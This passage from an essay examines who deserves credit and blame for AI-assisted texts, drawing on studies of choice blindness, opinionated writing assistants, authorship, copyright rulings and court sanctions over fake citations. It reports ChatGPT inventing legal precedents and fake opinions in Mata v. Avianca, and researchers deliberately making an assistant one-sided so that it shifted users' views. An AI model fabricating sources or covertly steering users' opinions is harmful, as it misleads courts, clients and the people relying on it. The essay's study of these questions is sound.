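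The drone experiment also shows that feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Nobody could have saved the drone on the last flight, yet people with six available actions felt more responsible than people with one. *Don't blame me* says that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but nobody had one in that crash. However, people with several options had probably crashed the drone on earlier flights by choosing badly, and they may have had those crashes in mind too. Their sense of responsibility may therefore have been partly accurate, though the ratings can't show how much.

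An agency could apparently make its caseworkers feel responsible by giving them a second draft to choose from. That might make them more careful, which would have some value, but it would not make them better able to prevent a wrong decision. Having only one option also does not always excuse a person. Frankfurt's willing addict could not have done otherwise but may still be responsible for taking the drug, and a caseworker who gladly sends the only letter available, knowing it is wrong, bears some blame.

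### How much a selection can convey

Information theory gives a rough measure, in bits, of how much a selection can shape a result. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options. Someone who picks one of *n* drafts conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, so picking one of four conveys up to 2 bits. Doubling the number of drafts raises this maximum by only one bit, and picking one of a thousand conveys at most about 10.

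A person conveys the maximum only if she is equally likely to pick any of the drafts. If she takes the first of four drafts 90 per cent of the time and divides her other picks evenly among the rest, she conveys about 0.63 bits on average. For a decision to approve or refuse, where *p* is the share of drafts she approves, the average is:

bits per decision = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

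A reviewer who approves 97 per cent of drafts conveys about 0.19 bits of information per decision, or about 23 bits over the caseworker's 120 files. Most of that comes from her refusals, which convey about 5 bits each. Each approval conveys only about 0.04 bits because it is easy to predict.

These figures are only illustrative. A common rough estimate is that English prose contains about one bit per character, so a letter of 1,500 characters would contain around 1,500 bits. Someone who picks that letter from four options supplies 2 of those bits. She would supply far more by telling the tool which facts to mention.

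Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, offer a measure of what people contribute through their instructions. It compares how improbable a text is for a language model with and without the person's input. If *x* is the input and *y* is the finished text, then:

human contribution = [*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y* | *x*)] / *I*(*y*)

Here *I*(*y*) is the information in the text, calculated as −log of the probability that the model would produce it unprompted. *I*(*y* | *x*) is the information that remains once the model has the input. The difference is the *mutual information* of the input and the text. If a text contains 1,000 bits by itself and 400 given the person's instructions, the person contributed 600 bits, or 60 per cent.

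To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of news articles, poems, patent abstracts and scientific paper abstracts. Language models produced new versions from the full text, a summary, the title or, except for poems, just the subject. The scores fell as the input became less detailed. In 96 per cent of 1,500 pairs of texts, human judges agreed with the measure about which text involved more human contribution, but the researchers had left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which would have been the hardest to judge. In real conversations with ChatGPT, one request to edit a text scored 93 per cent and one request for creative writing scored 16 per cent.

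The measure covers what a person puts in and leaves out any later choice among the results. Xie and colleagues caution that selecting, editing and compiling outputs may also be significant creative work, and that their score should not be equated with creativity or originality. The score also does not show whose ideas the input contained, so someone who pastes in a colleague's report and asks for a light polish would get a high score.

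The more basic limitation is that bits measure how much a choice influences the output, regardless of how the person made the choice. Someone who picks one of four drafts by rolling a four-sided die conveys the full 2 bits. A perfect reviewer who refuses the 3 per cent of drafts that are wrong conveys 0.19 bits per decision, and so does someone who refuses 3 per cent at random. When choosing between the two letters that differ only in tone, the caseworker conveys up to one bit about the tone and none about the benefits. A small number of bits can also matter a great deal. A jury that returns a verdict of guilty or not guilty conveys at most one bit, but that bit decides whether the defendant is convicted. The jury is responsible for the verdict because it was supposed to reach it by weighing the evidence, and we cannot tell from the number of bits whether it did.

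### Why final selection may not settle authorship

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, treats reasons as central to authorship. Someone may write dozens of prompts, generate hundreds of images and choose the final one, yet only react to what the system offers. Someone else may leave nearly all the execution to the machine but decide the work's theme, its structure and what counts as a good result. Cao thinks the second person has a much better claim to be the author. Neither the amount of manual work, nor the final selection, nor having the first idea settles who the author is.

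Cao gives the example of a user who asks for a cat in boots and gets one. The picture matches the request, but the system's default style may have determined almost everything else in it. A system that learns what the user tends to accept can make this worse, because it offers her more of the same and treats her acceptance as evidence that she wants it. It may have learned that she used to like blue without responding to any reason she has for using blue in this picture.

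The original theory of meaningful human control requires a system to track the relevant human reasons. Cao argues that this requirement suits creative work less well, because people often discover what they want to say while making something. Cao's proposed revision, *dynamic-reflexive tracking*, has four conditions. They are easiest to follow in an example, such as the person who asks for a letter of condolence and gets four versions.

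All four praise the dead man's kindness. As she reads them, she realises that what she will really miss is arguing with him. The first condition, *diachronic reason formation*, requires that her reasons can develop in this way during the work. The second, *reflective uptake*, requires her to evaluate the new reason and accept or reject it, rather than drift towards whatever the tool produces. She might ask herself whether his widow would want to read about the arguments, and decide that she would. The third, *trajectory efficacy*, requires the reason to affect what happens next, so the letter must change. The fourth, *contestability and redirection*, requires that she can refuse what the tool offers and take the letter in a direction it had not suggested. If every new draft goes back to his kindness, she can't do that through the tool and will have to write the passage herself.

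Cao also keeps a minimal form of tracing, which requires an identifiable person who understands roughly what the AI did and can answer for the key choices. Cao does not regard the conditions as a complete account of authorship.

If the woman had sent the third version simply because it read well, her reason would have affected which letter the widow received, but it could not have affected anything the four versions had in common. This seems a better way to put Cao's point than to say that selecting is a lesser activity than making. An anthology editor writes none of the poems, yet her standards can shape the whole book because she has thousands of poems to choose from and can keep looking until she finds what she wants. Cao's argument counts against treating the last click as proof of authorship, but it is compatible with selection sometimes shaping the result a great deal.

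The conditions need some adjusting for official letters. In most of the caseworker's files the law supplies the reasons, and it would be worrying if her reasons for stopping someone's benefits changed as she compared drafts. But where the rules ask whether a claimant had "good cause" to miss an interview, she has to form a view, which may change as she reads the file. The third and fourth conditions apply to all of her files. If she concludes that the family is entitled to its money, that conclusion must be able to change the outcome, even if the tool never drafted a letter that says so.

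#### Judgements without words, and reasons that come later

One objection is that many artists can't explain their decisions. A painter may know only that something is wrong with a corner of the canvas. Cao replies that such a judgement can still count as a reason if it consistently guides what the painter rejects and revises, and if the painter could reflect on it later. That is plausible for painting, but an official needs more because the family can demand an explanation. If an experienced caseworker feels that something is wrong with a draft, she has a good reason to open the file, but she can't cut off a family's income and tell them only that the claim felt wrong.

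Conversely, people can explain a decision well without having made it for the reasons they give. Cao accepts that someone who gets a striking image from an AI may sincerely say that it is exactly what she intended. The third condition therefore requires a reason to have made a difference during the work. If she says she cares about a principle but would have kept and thrown out the same things without it, the principle did not guide the work.

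Cao turns the conditions into questions for creators, adapted from those investors ask company founders. One is what kind of output they would reject even if it were technically impressive. Another is whether they can come up with a direction the system didn't offer, "rather than merely choosing among A, B, and C". Cao warns that an articulate person could answer them all well without having controlled anything, and suggests that future research compare people's answers with their revision histories and what they actually rejected. There is good experimental evidence that this comparison is necessary.

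### Defending a choice one did not make

*Choice blindness* is a person's failure to notice that the outcome of a choice is not what they chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first major experiment on it, in which participants looked at two photographs of women's faces and said which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the other photograph instead. Participants failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

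People might not care much about the faces of strangers, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They gave 160 people in a park a survey on a clipboard and asked them to rate how far they agreed with 12 statements, which covered general principles and topical issues. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden slip of paper had come away, reversing the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to read people's e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to.

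Participants corrected nearly half of the reversals, a much larger share than in the experiment with faces. But 69 per cent of them accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing. People noticed more reversals when they had agreed or disagreed more strongly with the particular statement, but they still missed about a third when their original rating was extreme.

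Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method of these two experiments, which did not involve machine outputs, to text written by AI. Fifty people read pairs of AI responses to questions and picked the better of each pair, a standard task that companies use to train language models. Four times per participant, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, labelled it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify their choice. They failed to report 91 per cent of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

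One question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose a response that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The response swapped in for it said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

These figures probably overstate how unaware people were. Some participants in Wu's experiment gave justifications that fitted the response they had originally chosen, which suggests they remembered something of it. In all, 40 per cent of participants showed some sign of awareness. Some may have noticed the swap but thought it wasn't worth mentioning in a paid online task. Participants also had no strong connection to the texts and could not compare the two responses again.

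The experiments also don't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The participant who picked the response about Venus may have picked it because it was better and then forgotten. Choice blindness is a failure to keep track of a choice after making it, and someone can choose for a good reason without remembering either the reason or the choice. But the experiments do undermine the practice of judging whether a choice was real by asking the person about it afterwards. The participants gave reasons that sounded sincere, and as Korsgaard would expect of people who endorse something, they could say what made the response good, even though it was not the one they had picked.

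If the family appeals two months later, the benefits agency may ask the caseworker why she signed the letter. She will have handled several thousand files since, and with the signed letter in front of her she may well come up with a good argument for it, whatever she thought at the time. A one-line note she wrote herself when she made the decision would be better evidence of her reasons. If the tool drafts the note too, it shows only what the tool produced.

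### Whether the judgement is one's own

A note made at the time could still record an opinion that the caseworker got from the tool. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, showed that a writing assistant can influence both what people write and what they think. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue that social media is either good or bad. Participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards.

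The assistant ran on GPT-3, now a very old model, and the researchers deliberately made it one-sided. The experiment therefore shows that such an influence is possible, but provides little evidence of how strongly current assistants affect people in ordinary use.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence works, again with an opinionated assistant based on GPT-3. They analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 other writers while replaying their sessions on screen. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they thought. Writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion and, if they did, developed it further. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted word for word. The writers did not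 notice this influence, and they felt fully in control because they could always change the text.

Cao responds to such worries by arguing that nobody forms opinions in isolation. Artists learn from teachers, friends, markets and traditions, and we don't conclude that their work belongs to someone else. An AI may even change a person's mind in a way that makes her more creative. According to Cao, the important question is whether she can reflect on the influence and then absorb, question or reject it. The influence becomes a problem when it is hard to identify or resist.

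The first part of this is surely right, but the test can be read in two ways. If it requires only that people *can* reject an influence, then all of these writers passed, since any of them could have deleted a suggestion. A caseworker who has three minutes and a button marked "refuse" would pass too. If it requires that people recognised the influence and thought about it, the writers whom Bhat and colleagues studied mostly failed. But most people would fail that version for many of their opinions, because they no longer know which teacher or newspaper they came from.

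A better test might be whether the person would still stand by the text if she knew how the machine had affected it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on three political questions. An AI model then wrote its own version of each paragraph from the writer's rating of the proposition, her bullet points or her full text, and she could edit it until it reflected her opinion. Unlike the people in the earlier experiments, these writers had already put their views into words, and the models were not told to push a particular side.

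Writers edited the AI's version only 23 per cent of the time, and mostly in small ways. They preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones an AI had helped with. Writers seemed more confident to these readers when an AI had helped, by nearly 8 points on a 100-point scale, and more extreme in their politics, by about 4.5 points. Most writers had said they would not want an AI to make them seem more extreme.

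In a follow-up study with 669 new writers, some saw a warning before they edited and again before they chose. Depending on the group, the warning said AI tends to distort writing in ways people dislike, in ways they like, or both. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it. When the researchers made the AI's versions less extreme, writers became less willing to accept them, so some of the qualities writers liked may be the same ones that misrepresented them.

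On one reading, these writers made a real choice. They knew about the influence, had their own paragraph to compare with, and still chose the AI's version. They may have decided that a clearer paragraph was worth a little exaggeration. But a writer can't learn from a general warning which sentence makes her sound extreme. She is much like a caseworker who knows that 5 per cent of the drafts are wrong but not which ones. Researchers could learn more by showing each writer how readers had judged her two paragraphs, pointing out the phrases responsible, and then letting her choose again. If she still kept the AI's version, it would be hard to deny that the choice was hers.

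Satisfaction is also not a reliable sign that a text expresses its writer. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people who relied heavily on a language model to write an essay found the result less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without one did, but were about as satisfied with it. People who used the model only to look things up or get advice rated their essays about the same as people who wrote without it did.

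How much a person contributes beforehand also seems to matter. Röttger and colleagues found that the AI's version changed readers' impressions of the writer by about 10 points on average when the model had only a rating or bullet points, and by 5 or 6 points when it had the writer's full paragraph.

The caseworker can't write 120 letters before reading the tool's versions, but in the few files that depend on a question such as good cause, she could read the claimant's explanation and write down her own answer before seeing the draft. If the draft then changed her mind, she could notice the change and ask whether the draft had given her a good reason for it.

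## Do credit and blame for an output belong to the same person?

A caseworker who writes down her own answer before opening the machine's draft can take credit for doing so, but she does much less on most files. It would be odd to praise her for drafts that were already right when she opened them, but natural to criticise her for sending a family a letter she hadn't read.

### Why carelessness is enough for blame but not for credit

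Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that someone who publishes a generated text may be fully to blame if a careless error in it does harm, but earn little credit if it does good. On traditional theories of blame, a person can be responsible for a bad result she didn't intend if she was reckless or negligent. To deserve credit for a good result, she must put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice, and a language model lets people produce text with hardly any of these. A student who hands in an exam paper written by ChatGPT deserves no marks for it, but she would still be to blame if it libelled her teacher.

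This asymmetry comes from the user's duty, not from a difference in what she causes. The caseworker's job is to stop wrong letters, so letting one through can be a failure, while letting a right one through is the least anyone expects of her. Her causal role is the same in both cases, since all the letters would still have gone out if she had stayed at home and the agency had posted the drafts unsigned.

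The asymmetry between credit and blame is widest when the user is careless. Someone who checks every figure in a generated report earns some credit for her effort, and perhaps her skill, if the report is good, and the checking may excuse her if a hidden error does harm. The caseworker can likewise earn credit for the wrong drafts she stops, though there may be very few. One could also admire her for doing a dull job conscientiously, but that is credit for her diligence, not for the agency's correct decisions.

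If nobody can claim those decisions as an achievement, the result is what John Danaher and Sven Nyholm called an *achievement gap* in 2021. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Danaher and Nyholm, expect such gaps to spread as people move from producing text and recommendations to supervising the systems that produce them. The results may be good, but many will not be the workers' achievements. A caseworker who once wrote her own decisions could take pride in a well-reasoned letter. Her agency's letters may now be better, but she can no longer take that pride in them and is still blamed for mistakes.

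In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) describe a similar gap from the reader's side. A teacher gives Alice an A+ for a paper that ChatGPT wrote, and says she learned something from it. The teacher is praising Alice for insight and craft that Alice did not use. The praise can't simply pass to ChatGPT either, because on Van Woudenberg et al.'s view it has no beliefs or intentions. Some of the missing credit could go to the people who built the system, though they did not have Alice's topic in mind.

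### How people hand out credit and blame

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested whether the public judges this way. They analysed answers from 1,802 people in four countries. Each participant read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and then published it. Robin had used a standard language model, a personalised model fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing, or no AI. The post turned out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

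The table shows the differences in ratings between groups, in points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. A programming error made the data from the no-AI groups in Singapore unusable.

| Country | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised compared with standard | Blame: standard model compared with no AI | Blame: personalised compared with standard |
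|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | no data | +17.6* | no data | +3.7 |

Using a standard model reduced the credit Robin received for the useful post in all three countries with a no-AI group, but did not significantly reduce the blame for the harmful post in any of them. British participants blamed Robin more with AI than without it. One American participant explained, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Every group also gave more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one, but that comparison proves little because credit and blame were on different scales.

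Robin got about as much credit for a post written with a personalised model as for one written without AI. Robin had done no extra work on this post, so participants apparently gave credit for the earlier writing. If credit requires effort, then, that effort can come long before the result. Chinese participants were the exception. Personalisation did not significantly raise the credit they gave Robin, and it slightly raised the blame. The rise in blame was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to it.

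Robin skims the post in every version, including the one without AI. The experiment therefore shows how people judge careless users, but not whether careful checking would have restored some of the credit.

In another experiment, 602 people judged an author who had a low, medium or high degree of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. How much authorship and responsibility they gave the author depended on the amount of help, but not on whether it came from a person or an AI. However, they gave a human assistant more authorship and responsibility than an AI that had helped as much. An author who relies on an AI therefore seems to give up as much credit as one who relies on a person, while the AI gains less than the person would. If those judgements are right, some of the credit goes to nobody, which fits the idea of an achievement gap.

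The way people describe a system can also change who gets the credit. In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated with a machine-learning algorithm, for $432,500, and told the public that it was "not the product of a human mind". Obvious, a Paris collective, had selected, printed and marketed the image, and it kept the money, while Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code the collective seems to have lightly adapted, got nothing.

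Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, gave people a story modelled on this case. Some read a version that described the AI as a human artist's tool, and others read one that described the AI as the artist. Those who read about an AI artist held the AI and the technologist who created the learning algorithm more responsible, and the human artist less. They shifted awards and fines in the same way. The description had a similar effect on credit when the work won acclaim and on blame when it broke copyright law.

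An agency that called its tool a "digital case officer" might similarly lead the public to hold the caseworker less responsible and the vendor more responsible, even if neither had acted differently. But in the stories that called the AI an artist, it also behaved more independently, so Epstein and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect came from the wording.

On average, participants held the artist most responsible, followed by the curator, who selected the final image and brought it to auction, then the technologist, and then the people whose pictures had trained the algorithm. Participants evidently thought that selecting and selling a work deserved a substantial share of the responsibility, though we can't tell from the ranking how much of that share was for selecting it.

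### Signing without feeling like the author

People also put their names to texts that they do not regard as theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each posted four postcards on a website about an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one postcard themselves. GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one, chose another from three versions, and had to accept the third as written.

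The 30 participants felt that the three AI postcards belonged mostly to the AI. Yet for each of these postcards, at most seven of them mentioned the AI when filling in the author's name. More than half thought disclosing an AI's help should not be compulsory, and several worried that readers would value the postcard less.

People felt no more in control when they chose one of three versions than when they got a single one, but they did feel more in control when they could edit. In the drone experiment, by contrast, people felt more responsible with two selectable actions than with one. The results may differ because the drone's overseers could save or crash it by choosing, while three machine-written postcards from the same city are probably much alike. With only 30 participants, Draxler and colleagues could also have missed a small effect of choosing.

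In a second study, 96 people chose the author's name from a menu that included the AI. Of these, 71 credited the AI, so many people in the first study may have left it out because nothing reminded them to mention it. When the researchers attributed a postcard to a human ghostwriter called Sasha, 79 people credited Sasha. One participant explained that "we don't want to hurt their feelings, right?" Participants felt that a postcard was more their own when an AI had supposedly written it than when Sasha had, perhaps because they saw the AI as a tool.

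Ghostwriting shows that credit and blame for a text can belong to different people without leaving a gap in responsibility. A politician who reads a speech gets some credit for its policies, while the speechwriter deserves most of the credit for its phrasing. If the speech contains a lie that the politician could easily have checked, she can't excuse herself by saying that somebody else wrote it.

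### Sharing the credit

Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many‑hands problem of generative‑AI outputs*, think that a group creates each output and that it is a mistake to look for one creator. The group may include the user, the system and the people who produced its training data. They think each member deserves credit according to features of their contribution, such as how much difference it made, how original it was, how much control and leadership it involved, and how much time and effort it took. How much these features count depends on how direct the contribution was. For example, a friend who lends a painter a studio contributes indirectly, because the loan makes the paintings possible but does not shape any particular one.

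Their two main examples show how the user's share of the credit can vary. Jake types "cat on a mat" into the image generator Stable Diffusion, gets four pictures and picks the first. He had no particular picture in mind and would have been happy with others, so the system has a stronger claim to credit than he does. Jill, an experienced artist, wants a picture of a polluted ocean in the palm of a hand. She starts from her own sketch, poses the hand and revises the picture many times until it matches her idea. She deserves a large share of the credit, and the system is closer to a tool.

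Developers usually get less credit for a particular picture, because they build a system that can make pictures but don't intend any specific one. An individual artist may have a stronger claim to credit. If someone asks for a cheese wheel shaped like Donald Trump, and the system can produce it largely because it learned from one painter's distinctive pictures of things made of cheese, that painter's work may have been crucial to the result.

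Khosrowi and colleagues answer the objection that software cannot deserve credit with a variation in which Jake asks an artistic friend for a picture of a cat and chooses from a few that she sketches. She would clearly deserve credit, and they see no good reason to deny it to a system that contributes in a similar way. But the friend can be proud of her sketch, put it in a portfolio or resent Jake for claiming it, and as far as anyone knows, Stable Diffusion can't. Naming the system is still useful because people then know how little of the picture came from Jake.

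Their account works less well for blame. They imagine Jake entering an innocent prompt and getting pictures full of racist stereotypes, and they find it implausible to hold him responsible. That seems right while the pictures are only on his screen. But if he looks at one and then publishes it, he is fully to blame for publishing it, however little he contributed to the picture.

Credit may also be divided among contributors in a way that responsibility is not. For Khosrowi and colleagues, the user has less control over an output when the system has more, so a larger contribution by the system can reduce the user's credit. On Kiener's view, by contrast, a person is no less answerable because others are answerable too. The caseworker may therefore have to answer in full for a letter even though she would have to share credit for its merits with the engineers, the legislators who wrote the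 rules and the officials whose old letters the tool was trained on.

### The user as a senior author

Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Without Writing*, give users more credit. They compare two professors. Smith gives a junior researcher called Charlie the thesis for a paper, a rough structure and some references. Charlie writes a draft, Smith criticises it, and Charlie revises it. Smith checks the argument and the citations and adds her name as senior author without writing a word. Jones does the same with a language model in place of Charlie. In many scientific fields Smith counts as an author, so if Jones contributed just as much, she must be an author too.

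A reader who thinks authors must write can accept the argument and still reject both Smith's and Jones's claims to authorship, but Hurshman and colleagues point out that many researchers would then lose authorship they now have. They allow that poetry and literary prose may be different, because finding the words is a large part of a poet's work. They also treat whether Jones ought to work this way as a separate question from whether she is an author, since a human Charlie would have gained training and perhaps a job.

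Their comparison supports giving Jones as much credit as Smith, but Smith shares the credit for her paper with Charlie. Jones is listed as sole author, so readers may give her Charlie's share as well. Hurshman and colleagues see this unfairness as a practical reason to list the model as an author, though they don't commit to doing so. *Return of the solo author* (2026) argues that a single name on a scientific paper no longer shows that one researcher did all the work. A statement of what Jones and the model each did would correct the impression that she did all the work, without treating the model as a colleague.

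Jones may also have to check more than Smith does. Smith can reasonably trust a good junior researcher with some details, and the researcher can answer for his own mistakes. The model can't answer for its mistakes, so Jones may have to vouch for every part of the paper. Hurshman and colleagues suggest that this could make her contribution more authorial than Smith's. If so, checking the paper earns her some of the credit as well as making her fit to take the blame.

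Few people who use AI do as much as Jones. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* compares them to patrons who commission art. A patron may dictate a painting's theme and much of its content, as patrons did for the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, without being considered an artist. Jones is more than a patron because she criticises the drafts and has them changed. Jake, who accepts the first cat, does less than a demanding patron would. The comparison is limited, though, because a painter, unlike an AI, can take the credit that the patron does not get.

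The caseworker doesn't fit the role of senior author. She doesn't choose the letter's claim or the structure of its argument, and she has little time to ask for a better draft. Van Woudenberg and colleagues borrow a distinction from St Bonaventure between an author, who writes "his own words", and people who copy or compile the words of others. They allow that someone can be an author by dictating a text, but the caseworker didn't dictate the letter, so by their standard she is closer to a copyist whose signature has legal weight.

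In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026), who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, proposes separating responsibility from credit. Schuklenk thinks a named person should answer for whatever she submits, however she produced it, and universities and funders can then work out who deserves the credit if they want to. The benefits agency could similarly record the errors each caseworker caught separately from her signature.

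### Copyright in what a person selects

Copyright gives a person control over copying rather than a reward for merit, but officials and courts have still had to decide how much someone must contribute to get it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that whether someone qualifies depends on how much labour or creativity they show, and that a work with too little human input has no author.

In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control to count as the output's authors, even if they revise a prompt many times. The Office compared repeated revision to re-rolling dice, because it gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. By this reasoning, someone who picks one of four machine-written letters of condolence does not own the copyright in it. She can own the copyright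 in any of her own writing that is still recognisable in the letter, in any creative changes she makes to it, and in a creative selection and arrangement of several outputs.

In the same month, the Office registered an image called *A Single Piece of American Cheese* on that last basis. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke, had made it by repeatedly marking an area of a picture, having the system fill it in and selecting among the results. The registration covers how he selected and combined the generated pieces, but not the pieces themselves. His selections shaped the picture far more than Jake's did, because each result he chose became part of what he worked on next.

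The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his machine as the sole author of a picture. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that American copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had made and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the appeals court to consider it. The case therefore settles little about whether people who select or revise outputs count as authors.

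Chinese courts have sometimes been more willing to protect prompting and selecting. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man who had used Stable Diffusion to generate a picture of a young woman owned the copyright in it, because he had made creative choices by designing prompts, adjusting settings and picking the result. A court in Zhangjiagang later refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, whose maker could not produce records of how she had created them. People readily defend choices they never made, so it seems sensible to ask for such records before crediting anyone with selecting.

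A person can be liable for a picture without owning any rights in it. Someone who generates an image with a one-line prompt and publishes it may have to pay damages if it copies an artist's work, even though she contributed too little to the image to own its copyright and stop others from copying it.

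## Rules that hold the signer responsible

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for every case it cites, no matter who or what found it. Scientific journals treat authors in much the same way. Courts and journals kept these rules when language models arrived, so someone can nearly always be held responsible for an invented citation, but it is less clear that the rules make that person check the citations.

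### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs and presents a filing in an American federal trial court certifies that existing law supports its arguments, as far as a reasonable inquiry can show, according to the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a survey of court orders by the legal-data company Vaquill. By signing, the lawyer therefore claims to have made that inquiry. A lawyer who checked carefully and still missed something may have a defence.

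The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, searched for precedents with ChatGPT, which invented several. Schwartz was not admitted to that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, without reading any of the cases in it. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that existing rules gave lawyers a "gatekeeping role". He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, the fine was also for their conduct after the airline's lawyers could not find the cases. Mata's lawyers had stood by the cases and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

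In June 2025, the English High Court ruled on two cases together in *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man against a London council had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI. The judges concluded that she had either deliberately included fake citations or lied about using AI, and that either would justify contempt proceedings. They chose not to start any, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision, but referred her to her regulator. In the other case, a claim for £89 million, a solicitor had relied on his client's own legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The judges said that guidance to lawyers had not been enough, and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to act and would be asked in future cases whether they had.

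American judges have been clearest about when the wrong occurs. In a 2026 order, *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, placed the wrong at signing and filing, not at research and drafting. The firm had unlicensed law graduates write its immigration arguments, and according to Vaquill, its lawyers did not vet the citations. Cigna's doctors similarly signed denials they had not read. The court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, mainly because they had not been honest about the use of AI.

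English judges have objected to AI drafting itself in at least one case. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could write. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. It makes sense to treat victim statements differently from legal citations, because anyone can look up a citation, but a victim's statement has value only if it conveys what the victim has to say.

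Judges also consider more than the signature when they set penalties. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming court fined the lawyer who had drafted the motions $3,000 and two colleagues who had signed without reviewing them $1,000 each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke conduct rules. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them but not against the third, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors. In practice, the rule is closer to Duff's strict answerability than to strict liability, because a lawyer who signs must explain the errors and the size of the penalty depends largely on the explanation.

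### Whether sanctions have reduced the errors

By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had identified 2,334 decisions worldwide involving invented material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British count reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

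The heaviest American penalty in the database, as of October, came from an Oregon dispute over a family winery, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The plaintiffs' briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained fabricated quotations. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* shows how the total of $110,204.38 came about:

- $7,500 for the 15 cases, at $500 each
- $8,000 for eight quotations, at $1,000 each
- $94,704.38 towards the other side's legal fees

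The judge added the fees because a fixed amount per fake might not deter anyone. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and some might decide that skipping the research was worth $500.

The lead lawyer owes most of the money, but an Oregon lawyer who had sponsored his appearance owes $14,205.66. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*, the Oregon lawyer said he had not written, reviewed or signed the briefs. The court held that his choice to exercise no oversight was itself the violation. If the rule had applied only to lawyers who signed, he could have avoided responsibility by not getting involved.

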